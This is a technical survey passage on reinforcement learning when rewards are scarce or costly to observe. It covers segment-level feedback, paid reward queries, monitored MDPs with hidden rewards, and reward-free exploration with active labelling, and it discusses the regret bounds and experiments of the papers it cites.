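Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study how much the agent gains if a rater scores several parts of an episode separately, in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. They divide each episode of H steps into m segments of equal length. Rewards lie between −r_max and r_max and don't depend on the step. A segment's score is either its total reward or a thumbs up with probability μ(x), where x is the segment's average total reward.

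Unlike Chatterji and colleagues, they use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as evidence about the rewards, and the agent still tries to maximise the total reward. The best policy then depends only on the current state and step, so ordinary planning works.

Their algorithm for thumbs is SegBiTS. It assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. In each episode, the agent does the following:

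1. It finds the rewards that best explain all the thumbs so far, using logistic regression with a penalty on large values.
2. It builds a matrix from the visit counts of all past segments, which records how much it knows about each mixture of states and actions.
3. It draws random noise, larger for mixtures it knows less about, and adds it to the estimated rewards.
4. It plans the best policy for these noisy rewards.
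5. It follows that policy and receives one thumb for each of the m segments.

The noise must be large enough that, reasonably often, the best policy's estimated value is at least as high as its true value. In the proof, this happens with a probability of at least 12% in each episode, as long as the confidence bounds hold.

The regret of SegBiTS grows with √T, multiplied by a polynomial in S, A and H and by the factor

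exp(H·r_max/2m).

The factor comes from the flat ends of the sigmoid curve. Suppose one 20-step trip earns 1 point per step, the maximum when r_max = 1, and another earns 0.95 per step. The last column is a calculation from the slope of the curve, not a result from the paper. It gives the number of episodes the agent needs to learn the better trip's total to within about one point.

| Segments m | Thumbs down, total 20 | Thumbs down, total 19 | exp(H·r_max/2m) | Episodes needed |
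|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 in a billion | 6 in a billion | 22,000 | 485 million |
| 5 | 1.8% | 2.2% | 7.4 | 280 |
| 10 | 11.9% | 13.0% | 2.7 | 95 |
| 20 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 1.6 | 100 |

With one thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating per trip, both trips get a thumbs up almost every time, so the agent can't determine which is better. Giving each trip five ratings nearly eliminates this problem.

Going from 10 segments to 20 no longer helps in this example, because a thumb is noisy however short the segment is, and the differences between short segments are small. By the same calculation, the most informative segments total about 1.5 or -1.5. If the rewards were a tenth as large, the whole trip would total 2, and one thumb for the trip would reveal more about that total than 20 thumbs for the separate steps.

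### Is the exponential factor unavoidable?

Du and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of at least the order

exp((1/2 − c)·H·r_max/m) × √(SAmT)

on some problem, where c can be any number between 0 and 1/2. In their hard problem, every choice is nearly perfect. The best action in the starting state leads to a state that pays r_max at every step, and the others lead to a state that pays slightly less. All segments almost always get a thumbs up, as in the first row of the table.

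The bound holds only once T is large enough, and the required number of episodes also grows exponentially. With 10 states, 4 actions, H = 20, r_max = 1, one segment and c = 0.1, it is about 19 billion. The factor √m fits the observation that very short segments make each thumbs-up or thumbs-down less useful.

The exponential factor also depends on the rater's threshold, the total score at which a thumbs up and a thumbs down are equally likely. The model fixes this threshold at zero. If good driving always scores far above zero, nearly every good drive gets a thumbs up, and the ratings do little to help the agent choose between good policies. A rater who became stricter as the driving improved could keep the ratings informative, but the model doesn't allow for this.

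Du and colleagues run experiments on a problem with 9 states, 5 actions, episodes of 100 steps and r_max = 0.5. One action leads to a good state with probability 0.9, and the other four do so with probability 0.1. Over 30,000 episodes, regret rises steeply as the number of segments falls from 20 to 1, while the factor exp(H·r_max/2m) increases from 3.5 to about 7 × 10¹⁰. Measured regret can't have grown in proportion to this factor, because an agent that always makes the wrong choice has a total regret of only about 2.4 million. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that regret rises with fewer segments than that it rises exponentially.

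Du and colleagues also extend SegBiTS to unknown transitions by adding a bonus for rarely tried actions. The exponential factor stays the same, and learning the transitions adds a term polynomial in S, A and H.

### Why more totals barely help

If each segment's score is its total reward, the number of segments hardly matters. For known transitions, the algorithm E-LinUCB has regret of order

SA√(HT),

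plus terms that hardly grow with T. The number of segments m appears only inside a logarithm. This also improves the earlier bound for one total per episode by a factor of √H. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(SAHT), which doesn't depend on m either. The two differ by a factor of √(SA), so they settle how regret depends on H and m but not how it depends on the number of states and actions.

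The agent is judged on the total reward of its policy, which the sum of the rewards already measures, even though 20 separate rewards contain more information than their sum. In this model, the noise in a score is the sum of the noise in the separate rewards. If each reward has a noise variance of 1, the total of a 20-step trip has a variance of 20. Four segment totals have a variance of 5 each, and their sum also has a variance of 20. Either way, the agent needs 20 episodes to estimate the trip's average total to within about one point.

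The same cancellation appears in the least-squares estimate. Suppose an agent takes the same action in the same state at all 20 steps. A single total includes that reward 20 times, so it contributes 20²/20 = 20 units of information. Four segment totals contribute 5²/5 = 5 units each, or 20 together. Using more segments can help the agent separate the rewards of different actions, which is useful on some problems, but it doesn't improve the order of the worst-case regret.

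This relies on longer segments having noisier scores. But a human rater might make an error of similar size whether the clip lasts five seconds or a minute. The sum of four such scores would then be noisier than a single score for the whole trip, so more segments could make the agent's estimate of the total worse.

E-LinUCB begins with a period of planned exploration, using a mixture of policies that makes the least-known direction of the rewards as well known as possible. It then starts acting optimistically. The method is too slow for large problems, so Du and colleagues test it with 3 states, 5 actions and 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Regret stays almost the same for small m and falls slightly for large m.

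For unknown transitions, their algorithm LinUCB-Tran has regret of order (1 + r_max) S^(5/2)A²H√T, again with no real dependence on m.

### Choosing where to cut

In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend these results to problems with too many states to list. They describe each state-action pair by d known numbers and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in them. For segment totals with known transitions, they prove upper and lower bounds that match at d√(HT), up to logarithmic factors. For thumbs, when r_max is at least 1/2, their lower bound contains the full factor exp(H·r_max/2m), without the small loss c.

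Segment scores are harder to use when transitions are unknown, because the agent's uncertainty about rewards concerns whole segments but it has to plan one step at a time. Liu and colleagues draw many noisy versions of the rewards, plan a policy for each with a bonus for uncertain transitions, and follow the policy that looks best. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be optimistic about the best policy. Their formula for the number of draws gives 116 per episode for the 20,000 episodes in their main experiments.

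They also let the agent choose the segments. After finishing an episode, the agent looks at what happened, decides how many segments to make and where to cut, and then receives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each. For example, a self-driving car could put a difficult junction in its own segment. This gives the agent back some of the choice it has with single-step queries.

Their regret bound gives little reason to use this freedom, because for a given number of segments, the bound is lowest when all segments have the same length. Each segment of ℓ steps adds a term of about exp(ℓ·r_max) under a square root, so one long segment can outweigh all the others. For a 20-step episode with r_max = 1, the terms for four segments of 5 steps add up to about 600. With three segments of 2 steps and one of 14, they add up to about 1.2 million, which makes this part of the bound about 45 times as high after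 taking the square root.

That may be a limitation of the proof. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down becomes uninformative when the segment's total reward is far from zero, and the proof assumes the total is as far from zero as a segment of that length allows. But feedback on a long segment could be very informative if its good and bad moments cancel out. Liu and colleagues leave open whether an agent can do better by choosing where to cut based on what happened in the episode.

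Liu and colleagues' experiments don't answer this, because they use the same cuts in every episode. Equal segments did best. In the tests with equal segments and thumbs, regret fell substantially as m rose from 1 to 24, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the exponential factor. But with H = 24 and r_max = 0.1, that factor only falls from 3.3 to 1.05. The algorithm also adds random noise that can shrink as fast as 1/m², which may explain much of the improvement.

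### One total or one step?

An agent can receive one number per episode either as the total reward or as the reward for a single step it queries, and the two numbers are useful for different things. The calculation below assumes that each reward is an independent coin toss with a standard deviation of 0.5.

Suppose a car drives the same 20-step route 2,000 times. If it observes only the total reward for each trip, it can estimate the route's average total to within about 0.05. If it instead queries the reward for one random step per trip, it observes each step about 100 times and can estimate each step's average to within about 0.05. Those 20 errors combine to about 0.22 for the whole route, so the estimate from totals is √20, or about 4.5, times as accurate, but the car can't use it to tell which steps were good.

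Now suppose the car compares two actions at one junction by trying each on 1,000 trips while the rest of the route stays the same. The totals give the difference to within about 0.1, because they include the noise from the other 19 steps. Querying the junction on every trip gives the difference to within about 0.022. The single-step queries are 4.5 times as accurate, but only because they target the right step. If the car queried one random step per trip, it would observe the junction's reward only 50 times for each action, and the error would be 0.1, the same as with totals.

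The calculation doesn't include the rater's effort. A rater has to watch all 20 steps to give a total, but perhaps needs to watch only a few seconds to grade one manoeuvre.

The published regret bounds can't settle which kind of feedback is better, because they rest on different assumptions:

| Feedback per episode | Unknown rewards | What the agent maximises | Transitions | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
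| One single-step query on average (CBM-ULCVI) | SAH | Total reward | Unknown | √(SAH³T) |
| One total (UCBVI-TS) | SA | Total reward | Unknown | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√T |
| One thumb (Chatterji and colleagues) | d weights | Number of thumbs up | Unknown | √T, with factors including √κ |
| m totals (E-LinUCB) | SA | Total reward | Known | SA√(HT) |
| m thumbs (SegBiTS) | SA | Total reward | Known | exp(H·r_max/2m)√T, times a polynomial |

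Even the first two rows need converting. If rewards and transitions can differ at each step, every state counts as H separate states, and the bound for UCBVI-TS becomes S²A^(3/2)H^(7/2)√T. In the example with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, this is about 50,000 times the bound for single-step queries. Most of that gap comes from the algorithm and its analysis, because the later bound by Zhang, Chen and others is nearly optimal for the same feedback.

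Totals are a good substitute for separate rewards only under certain conditions, one of which is that the agent sees which states it visited. Zhuo and colleagues showed that without this information, the worst-case regret must grow exponentially with H.

The rewards must also have a simple enough structure. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs a two-step problem with known transitions in which the reward is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d numbers. An agent that sees the reward for each step can find a policy within ε of the best after about d²/ε² episodes, but an agent that sees only the total needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with d.

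For problems with many states, they also warn against first fitting a reward model to the totals and then exploring as if the model were correct. The agent can get stuck in behaviour that never produces the data needed to correct the model, however many episodes it plays. Their algorithm chooses the reward model and the value estimates together, so it stays optimistic about both. The number of episodes it needs grows with H³/ε² and with a measure of how much the visited states differ between policies.

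## When asking has a price or the reward is hidden

A query budget limits how many rewards an agent may see, but queries within the limit don't reduce its reward. A designer can instead subtract an amount c from the agent's reward for every query. The agent may then ask as often as it likes, but it has to work out when another answer is worth less than c.

In a bandit problem with A arms and T rounds, an agent that makes B queries loses about T√(A/B) in the worst case. With a price of c, its total loss is therefore about

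T√(A/B) + cB.

More queries reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when one more query would save as much reward as it costs, which happens at B = (T√A/(2c))^(2/3). The total is then about 1.9 × (cA)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The table shows the best number of queries for 4 arms and 10,000 rounds, leaving out constants.

| Price c | Queries | Lost reward | Paid for queries | Total |
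|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 200 | 100 | 300 |
| 0.1 | 2,154 | 431 | 215 | 646 |
| 1 | 464 | 928 | 464 | 1,392 |
| 10 | 100 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Raising the price a thousandfold raises the total loss only tenfold, because the agent asks less often. At prices below 0.01, the agent in this example should ask in every round, and its regret again grows with √T. That threshold falls as T grows, so at any fixed price the T^(2/3) rate applies once the run is long enough.

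No agent can improve on this order in the worst case, unless the price is so high that never asking is best. Suppose B is the largest average number of queries the agent makes on any problem. On that problem it pays cB, and the lower bound of Efroni and colleagues gives another problem on which it loses at least T√(A/B)/140. Whatever B is, the larger of these two losses is at least of order (cA)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

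Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) explain in *Active Reinforcement Learning* why losses grow faster when queries have a price than in an ordinary bandit problem. In the ordinary problem, an agent loses little by comparing two nearly equal arms, because the worse arm is almost as good. With priced queries, every observation costs c however close the arms are. If the gap is Δ, the agent needs about 1/Δ² queries to find the better arm, at a cost of about c/Δ². If it ignores the gap, it loses up to ΔT. These two amounts are equal when Δ is (c/T)^(1/3), and each is then c^(1/3) T^(2/3). For 10,000 rounds and a price of 1, this hardest gap is about 0.046. Merlis and colleagues showed that if the gaps are much larger, a number of queries that grows with ln T is enough. The agent's total payments then also grow with ln T.

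In *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014) study a version in which an adversary sets the rewards and the agent can pay c per arm to see as many arms as it likes in each round. An agent that buys B observations can see all A arms in B/A rounds. The bound of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues then gives regret of order T√(A ln A/B), which differs from the first term above only by a logarithmic factor. Seldin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their worst-case rates by more than logarithmic factors.

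### A price or a budget?

A price per query only makes sense if queries and rewards can be measured in the same unit. A company that pays customers for feedback can measure both in money. But the designer of a recommendation system would have to guess how many good recommendations make up for the annoyance of one question. If that guess is wrong by a factor of ten, the best number of queries changes by a factor of almost five. With a query budget, the designer only needs to know how many questions a user will put up with, such as 400.

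On the other hand, a budget doesn't determine when the agent should stop asking, which was Merlis and colleagues' objection to CBM. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, give the example of a medical trial of two cheap treatments, where doctors charge £5,000 to evaluate each additional patient. After 200 patients, the difference between the treatments is tiny. An agent that has to pay this price must compare £5,000 with the likely benefit to later patients, although somebody still has to express that benefit in pounds.

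Any query budget also implies a penalty per query. In the running example, the last of 400 queries reduces regret by about 1.25, so a designer who stops there is acting as if each query reduced total reward by 1.25, which is more than the agent can earn in a round.

### What an answer is worth

In a one-off search, a simple calculation shows when an answer is worth its price. *Contextual Pandora's Box* (Atsidakou, Caramanis and colleagues, 2022) describes a problem from economics in which a shopper wants a low price but pays for each shop visit. Suppose one shop charges either £20 or £80, with equal probability, and a visit costs £10. If the shopper's best offer so far is £40, the visit has a one in two chance of saving £20, so the average saving is £10, the same as the cost. The shopper should go only if the best offer is above £40, which is the shop's threshold. Martin Weitzman proved in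 1979 that the optimal strategy is to visit shops in order of their thresholds, lowest first, and stop when the best offer is below the next threshold.

Deciding whether to ask is harder for a learning agent, because one answer can affect thousands of later decisions. Krueger and colleagues call this problem active reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to see the resulting reward. Each time it looks, c is subtracted from its total reward. It can't ask about earlier steps, so it has to decide before it knows how the episode will turn out.

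The truck example from earlier shows how to calculate the value of an answer. Staying in lane is worth 1.0 in total. Pulling out is worth 0.4 + 0.8x, where x is the reward on open road. Suppose the agent assigns equal probability to x being 0.9 or 0.4. Pulling out is then worth 0.92 on average, so the agent stays in lane. If it learned that x was 0.9, it would pull out and earn 1.12, but if it learned that x was 0.4, it would still stay in lane. Learning x is worth 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 per episode, or 60 over 1,000 episodes.

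By contrast, an agent gains nothing by learning about a reward that it earns whatever it does, even if it knows nothing about that reward beforehand. Krueger and colleagues give the example of the opening position in chess, which occurs exactly once in every game, so learning its reward can't change any move.

Schulze and Evans illustrate this with two small problems. In Late Fork, the agent follows a corridor with only one action at each step until it reaches a fork with two actions at the end. It should ask only at the fork. In Early Fork, the choice comes at the start, and each action leads into its own corridor. All the later rewards depend on that choice, so the agent should ask about them all.

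A CBM agent doesn't distinguish between these cases, because its rule compares the width of a confidence interval with the budget. In Late Fork, it would query the unavoidable steps whenever it was uncertain enough about them. These queries don't change the worst-case order of regret, but when each query has a price, the agent pays it for no benefit.

### Why standard methods never ask

An optimistic agent that treats asking as just another action has no reason to ask. It plans as if its inflated estimates were correct, and an agent that already knew all the rewards would gain nothing from a query. It therefore values any action with a query at exactly c less than the same action without one.

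Schulze and Evans show that two other common methods fail for similar reasons. Thompson sampling also plans as if its current, randomly drawn model were true, so it never queries the reward. Methods that learn the value of each action from experience learn to avoid querying, because it always earns c less than not querying.

The agent could instead estimate how much a single answer would improve its decisions, but this makes it stop asking too early. Suppose it has seen 60 successes in 100 tries of one arm and 50 in 100 of another. One more observation can't change which arm looks better. Even if every further try of the second arm succeeded, it would take 25 to catch up. Each answer therefore looks worthless on its own, although a long series might be valuable.

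Krueger and colleagues therefore propose the mind-changing cost heuristic (MCCH) for bandit problems. The agent estimates how many queries in a row it would take for the second-best arm to catch up, and multiplies this number by c, the price per query. It keeps querying while the result is below an adjustable constant times the loss it expects from committing now to the arm that looks best. For the two arms above, their formula gives 205 queries. With 10,000 rounds left, committing would lose about 24 on average, by a normal approximation. If the constant is 1, the agent keeps querying when c is 0.1 but stops when c is 1.

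Once the agent stops querying, it never needs to start again, because it learns nothing from a round without a query and has one fewer round left in which to use an answer. In tests over 10,000 rounds, with query prices of 2 and 50, MCCH never quite beat the best competing method, but it performed more consistently across prices.

For longer episodes, they calculate the value of each reward separately, much as in the truck example. The agent then queries that reward up to

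k × (episodes left) × (value per episode)/c

times, where k is an adjustable constant. In the truck example, with k = 1 and a price of 10, it would ask about open road up to six times. The formula leaves out the reward the agent gives up to get there, which is 0.08 per trip on its current beliefs. It also assumes that the agent would learn the average reward exactly, whereas a real query returns one noisy reward.

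Krueger and colleagues tested this rule over 4,096 episodes in which the agent knew the transitions. It did well in a long corridor with a fork at the end, where only two states were worth asking about. In a chain of ten states with a reward only at the far end, the rule made the agent ask too often. A simpler method, which used simulations to choose one query limit for all states, did better. When each query took 10 off the agent's total reward, an agent that never asked also did remarkably well on the chain. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the task and the agent's optimistic initial beliefs, and they warn against treating the tests as a rigorous comparison.

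### Planning to learn

In principle, the agent can avoid such rules of thumb by treating its own beliefs as part of the state. A query then costs c and moves the agent to a better-informed state, and the best plan includes a query exactly when the information is worth more than c. This is difficult to compute because there are so many possible beliefs. For A arms with rewards of 0 or 1 and T rounds, Krueger and colleagues estimate the number to be on the order of T^(2A), which is 10³² for 4 arms and 10,000 rounds.

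Schulze and Evans approximate the best plan by simulating many possible futures. They start from BAMCP, an existing algorithm that builds a tree of possible actions and outcomes and uses a simple learned policy to estimate what happens beyond the tree. This policy learns only from rewards the real agent has seen, so a simulated agent that takes a penalty to see a reward then ignores what it saw. Asking therefore seems useless, and the real agent doesn't ask, which leaves the policy with nothing to learn from.

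BAMCP++ makes two changes to BAMCP. The simple policy also learns from the queries within each simulation, so the simulated agent can use the information it gets from them. The algorithm also runs several simulations from a new point in the tree before it decides which actions to explore further, because one unlucky simulation can make a query look bad.

They first tested both algorithms on two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Each query subtracted 0.5 from the score. Over 30 rounds, an agent that always played the better arm would earn 24 on average, and one that chose at random would earn 15. In games of more than 15 rounds, BAMCP++ came close to the best possible score minus the 1.5 deducted for three queries. BAMCP did little better than chance, and in the 30-round game it almost never queried the reward.

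They then compared BAMCP++ with two simpler methods at the same price per query: a version of MCCH for longer episodes, and First-N, which queries each action the first N times the agent takes it. The table gives the average total reward after subtracting the price of queries. In the fork problems, an agent can earn at most 1 per episode.

| Problem | BAMCP++ | MCCH | First-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 random problems with 5 states and 3 actions | 60.2 | 48.5 | 55.7 |
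| Late Fork, 30 episodes | 27.4 | 25.7 | 25.6 |
| Late Fork, 50 episodes | 43.5 | 42.1 | 45.2 |
| Early Fork, 30 episodes | 23.8 | 22.8 | 23.7 |
| Early Fork, 50 episodes | 32.9 | 39.3 | 42.9 |

Careful planning helps most in short runs, when the agent has little time to make up for the reward lost to unnecessary queries. In the longest Early Fork test, BAMCP++ had to plan over 250 steps but still used 200,000 simulations per decision, as in the smaller problems, and that was too few to find good plans. First-N also had an advantage, because all the rewards were 0 or 1 and a single value of N suited every action. If some rewards were much noisier than others, the agent would need to query those more often.

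### Acting in order to be observed

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. In a monitored Markov decision process, it may first have to do something else, such as press a button, fetch a measuring device or wait until its owner comes home. This model adds a second process, the monitor, with its own states, actions and rewards. The monitor's state and the agent's monitoring action determine whether the agent sees the true reward or a blank, but they don't affect the reward itself. For example, a household robot's true reward for spilling water is the same whether or not its owner is there to see it.

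The agent tries to maximise the sum of the ordinary rewards, whether or not it sees them, and the monitor's rewards, which are often negative. Active reinforcement learning is the special case in which a single action, "ask", always reveals the ordinary reward and subtracts c from the total.

The corridor of Parisi and colleagues, where an optimistic agent keeps taking the nearer coin without seeing its reward, is a problem of this kind. If the agent thinks each coin may be worth 1 and pressing the button reduces its reward by 0.2, then pressing it before taking a coin lowers the value of the agent's plan from 1 to 0.8. The agent is therefore sure that pressing the button is bad, even though it is unsure what the coins are worth. The only benefit of pressing it is information, which has no value to an agent that treats its model as correct.

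In the budget model, choosing actions and requesting rewards are separate decisions, so choosing actions optimistically does not harm the reward requests. When the agent must press a button to see rewards, it cannot separate these decisions, because it has to choose different actions to see any reward.

Parisi and colleagues restore the separation in another way, by making exploration independent of the estimated rewards. At each step t, the agent does the following:

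1. It finds the combination of state and action that it has tried least often. Its number of tries is N.
2. If ln t/N is above a fixed threshold, the agent heads for that combination.
3. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest estimated value.

The state includes the monitor's state, so taking the coin with monitoring on and taking it with monitoring off are separate combinations. To try both, the agent has to press the button, regardless of its estimates of the coins' value.

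The agent also has to learn how to reach each combination. It gives itself an artificial reward of 1 for getting there and learns a separate set of action values for each combination. It can always see this artificial reward, so hidden rewards never interfere with learning to explore. With 40 combinations, the agent needs 40 sets of action values, so the method as it stands suits only small problems.

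Exploration becomes rarer because ln t grows slowly. With a threshold of 0.1, the agent needs to have tried every combination about 92 times by step 10,000, and only about 138 times by step 1,000,000. Parisi and colleagues prove that the share of time spent exploring tends to zero and that the agent's behaviour converges to an optimal policy. They assume that the agent can get from any state to any other and can see every reward under some condition, and that the monitor never shows a false reward. The proof doesn't give a useful limit on how long convergence takes.

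They tested the method on small grid problems with five kinds of monitor. One showed nonzero rewards half of the time, at random. The others required the agent to take a penalty for each observation, press a button, find an available expert or carry out a sequence of monitoring actions. Over 100 runs, only their method found the optimal policy in the vast majority of runs for every problem and monitor. Optimism worked very well when all rewards were visible and actions had predictable results, but it failed even with the random monitor, which requires no penalized action. In that test, the agents replaced unseen rewards with their own estimates, and early errors in those estimates misled them.

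These experiments evaluated the policy the agent would follow if it stopped exploring, not the reward it lost while learning. The agent never reached the threshold at which it would have begun to exploit what it knew. The results therefore show that it can find a good policy, but give little information about its regret.

### Rewards that can never be seen

Some rewards may stay hidden whatever the agent does, for example because no sensor covers part of a building. An agent that is optimistic about such a reward will keep trying to see it. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) propose that the agent assume the worst instead. In one of their examples, an agent can move up to reach gold bars, right to reach a snake, or left to reach something it can never see, which may be a snake or a treasure chest. The agent should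 take the gold because that choice is minimax-optimal, meaning it does best if every permanently hidden reward has its lowest possible value.

The agent doesn't know in advance which rewards are permanently hidden, though. If it assumes the worst about everything it hasn't seen, it may never look. Their algorithm, Monitored MBIE-EB, therefore alternates between two kinds of episode:

- **Observe episodes.** The agent ignores the task and tries to see rewards it has never seen. It is optimistic about its chances. After n failed attempts, it assumes that the chance of seeing the reward is at most 1 − e^(−β/n). With β = 5, this is 39% after 10 failures and 5% after 100.
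- **Optimise episodes.** The agent is optimistic about any reward it has seen at least once and assumes the lowest possible value for the rest.

In practice, the number of observe episodes grows with the logarithm of the total number of episodes, so the agent spends a shrinking share of its time on hidden rewards without ever stopping entirely.

Kazemipour and colleagues prove the first bound for these problems that holds after a finite number of steps. It limits how often the agent's policy can be more than ε worse than the minimax-optimal one. With high probability, and up to logarithmic factors, the number of such steps is at most of order

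SAH/(ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ).

Here S and A are the numbers of states and actions of the environment and the monitor together, and H is the maximum length of an episode. The discount factor γ determines how much less a reward counts for each step the agent has to wait for it, and ρ is the smallest nonzero chance of seeing a reward. If a reward is visible only one time in 20, the bound is 20 times as high as if it were always visible. A lower bound for a simpler bandit problem shows that this dependence on ρ is essentially unavoidable. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the other factors make the bound 10¹³ times SAH/ρ.

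Monitored MBIE-EB did better than the earlier method of Parisi and colleagues on 43 of 48 test problems, and about equally well on the other five. In another test, some cells of a grid had rewards that were always hidden, and the agent saw the other rewards only 5% of the time even with monitoring on. It still learned to reach the treasure and avoid the cells whose rewards were always hidden. When it knew in advance how the monitor worked, it needed about 30% fewer steps.

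The earlier method kept visiting the hidden cells because it started with random estimates of their rewards and never observed the true values that would have corrected them. Kazemipour and colleagues note that it would also learn to avoid these cells if it started with pessimistic estimates. Pessimism was correct in this test because the hidden rewards were −10, the lowest possible value, but the same agent would never have collected a high reward in a hidden cell.

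### Guessing hidden rewards from similar ones

An agent can do better than assume the worst if situations with hidden rewards resemble ones where it has seen the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies a simulated robot that waters plants. The robot gets a reward of 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for overwatering, and −0.2 for spilling water on the floor. The problem has more than 10²¹ states, too many to learn one by one, so the robot trains a neural network on the rewards it sees to predict the hidden ones.

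In the first test, the robot could ask to see the reward for its current action, at a penalty of 0.2. With the reward predictor, it soon stopped asking and watered the plants almost optimally. Two simpler approaches did worse. A robot that treated every hidden reward as zero kept asking all the time, and one that learned only from steps with visible rewards kept asking whenever it watered a plant.

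They then made rewards visible only in the left half of the room. A robot that treated every state separately could never know whether to water plants on the right. But the network learned what watering a dry plant was worth on the left and predicted the same on the right, so the robot did about equally well in both halves.

The same ability can mislead the robot. When Mohammedalamen and Bowling added cacti to the right half only, where watering one carried a penalty of 1, the robot watered them about as often as the other plants. Cacti looked different from other plants in the network's input, but the network had never been trained on a penalty for watering one. The network's average squared error on hidden rewards was about two billion times its error on visible ones, partly because it predicted visible rewards almost perfectly.

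As a remedy, they trained 500 networks from different random starting points. The networks all fit the visible rewards but may disagree about unfamiliar plants. The robot repeatedly draws ten networks at random and improves its policy according to the most pessimistic one, or the average of the five most pessimistic. They tested this method in a room with two halves. In the left half, the robot could see the results of watering ordinary plants and cacti. The right half also contained plants of unknown kinds.

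With a single network, the robot watered one unknown kind about four times per episode, more often than it watered ordinary plants on the left. Both cautious versions watered the unknown kind about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. The single network's rate varied a lot between runs, and the 95% confidence interval for its average is 0.8 to 8.

This caution is less extreme than assuming the worst about every hidden reward, because the robot still waters familiar plants on the right. But it depends on the networks making different predictions. If all 500 wrongly predicted that an unknown plant needed water, the robot would water it even if it followed the most pessimistic prediction. A cautious robot might also fail to water an unknown plant that needed it.

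## Choosing which recorded steps to label

In most of the methods so far, the agent gathers experience and requests rewards in the same run. But often the experience comes first. A car company may already have years of driving logs when it starts paying people to grade them, or it may let an agent practise in a simulator that shows where each action leads but not whether the result is good. The agent can then look through all the recorded steps before it requests its first label, meaning the reward for one recorded action.

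This also changes the goal. Regret is the right measure when mistakes during learning do harm, as when doctors try treatments on real patients. Mistakes in a simulator harm nobody, and those in an old log have already happened, so the final policy is what matters. The results below therefore bound ε, the gap between the final policy's value and the best policy's.

An agent with low regret also ends up with a good policy. If the starting states always come from the same distribution, a past policy picked at random, as in greedy querying, falls short of the best policy by Reg(T)/T per episode on average. But an agent can find a good policy and still have high regret, because the most informative action may have a low reward. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) constructs bandit problems in which the reward of one special arm reveals which arm is best,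 so two noiseless queries are enough to find it. The paper also proves that no single algorithm can always achieve both the fewest queries and the lowest regret.

### Exploring without rewards

If there are no recordings yet, the agent has to make some that will be useful for a reward it doesn't know. In *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) let the agent run episodes without seeing any rewards. The agent then receives a reward function and must compute a good policy from the recordings alone. To collect them, it first learns policies for each combination of state and step, using an artificial reward of 1 for reaching that combination and 0 for everything else. It then records many episodes with policies drawn at random from this collection. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, because they barely affect any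 policy's value. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a target error of ε, about H⁵S²A/ε² episodes are enough, with high probability, for every possible reward function at once. Any method needs at least on the order of S²AH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues note that this is S times as many as for a reward known in advance. With a known reward, the agent only has to learn the average value of the next state, but for arbitrary rewards it needs the probabilities of all S next states.

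Later methods explore more directly. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) uses the agent's uncertainty as the artificial reward, which also works when there are too many states to list. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) describes an algorithm that reduces the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward.

### Labels that don't depend on the target accuracy

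Kong and Yang (2023), in *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning*, add a person who labels a few of the recorded steps. The person calls each action "good" or "bad" and sometimes answers wrongly. The method works as follows:

1. The agent explores without rewards and records the states and actions.
2. For each of the H steps of an episode, it chooses N recorded combinations of state and action.
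3. The person labels them.
4. The agent fits a model that predicts the chance of the answer "good". It sets the reward to 1 where this chance is above 1/2 and to 0 elsewhere.
5. It plans a policy using the recorded transitions and these rewards.

To choose each combination, the agent considers all pairs of models whose outputs are nearly the same on the combinations already chosen. It then adds the combination on which the outputs of such a pair can differ most. These choices don't depend on the person's answers, so the agent can hand over the whole list at once.

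The number of labels is at most of order

H · dim²/Δ²,

up to logarithmic factors. Here Δ is not the gap between two options but the margin in the person's answers. For every state and action, the chance of the answer "good" must differ from 1/2 by more than Δ. If the person is always right at least 80% of the time, Δ is about 0.3.

The number dim measures how complicated the possible models are. It is the larger of two quantities:

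- **The Kolmogorov dimension.** Approximating every possible model to within a small error α takes about (1/α)^k models, and k is the Kolmogorov dimension.
- **The eluder dimension.** Take the longest sequence of state-action combinations in which knowing the model's values on the earlier ones, to within about α, never determines the next one to the same accuracy. The eluder dimension is the length of this sequence divided by ln(1/α), as α goes to zero.

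For linear and logistic models with d features, both are at most of order d. With 5 features, 20 steps and a margin of 0.3, the formula gives about 5,600 labels, leaving out constants and logarithms.

The target accuracy ε does not appear in the formula. After N labels, the largest remaining disagreement between plausible models is about dim/√N. Once this is well below Δ, the predicted chance is on the correct side of 1/2 for every recorded step, so all the learned rewards are exactly right. Any remaining error comes from the transitions, and the agent can reduce it by exploring more, without asking the person for more labels.

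By comparison, CBM-ULCVI with one query per episode has an average loss of about √(SAH³/T). For 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, reaching ε = 1 takes about 320,000 queries and ε = 0.1 takes 32 million, again ignoring constants. The algorithm has to estimate average rewards, and these estimates never become exact.

### What the margin costs

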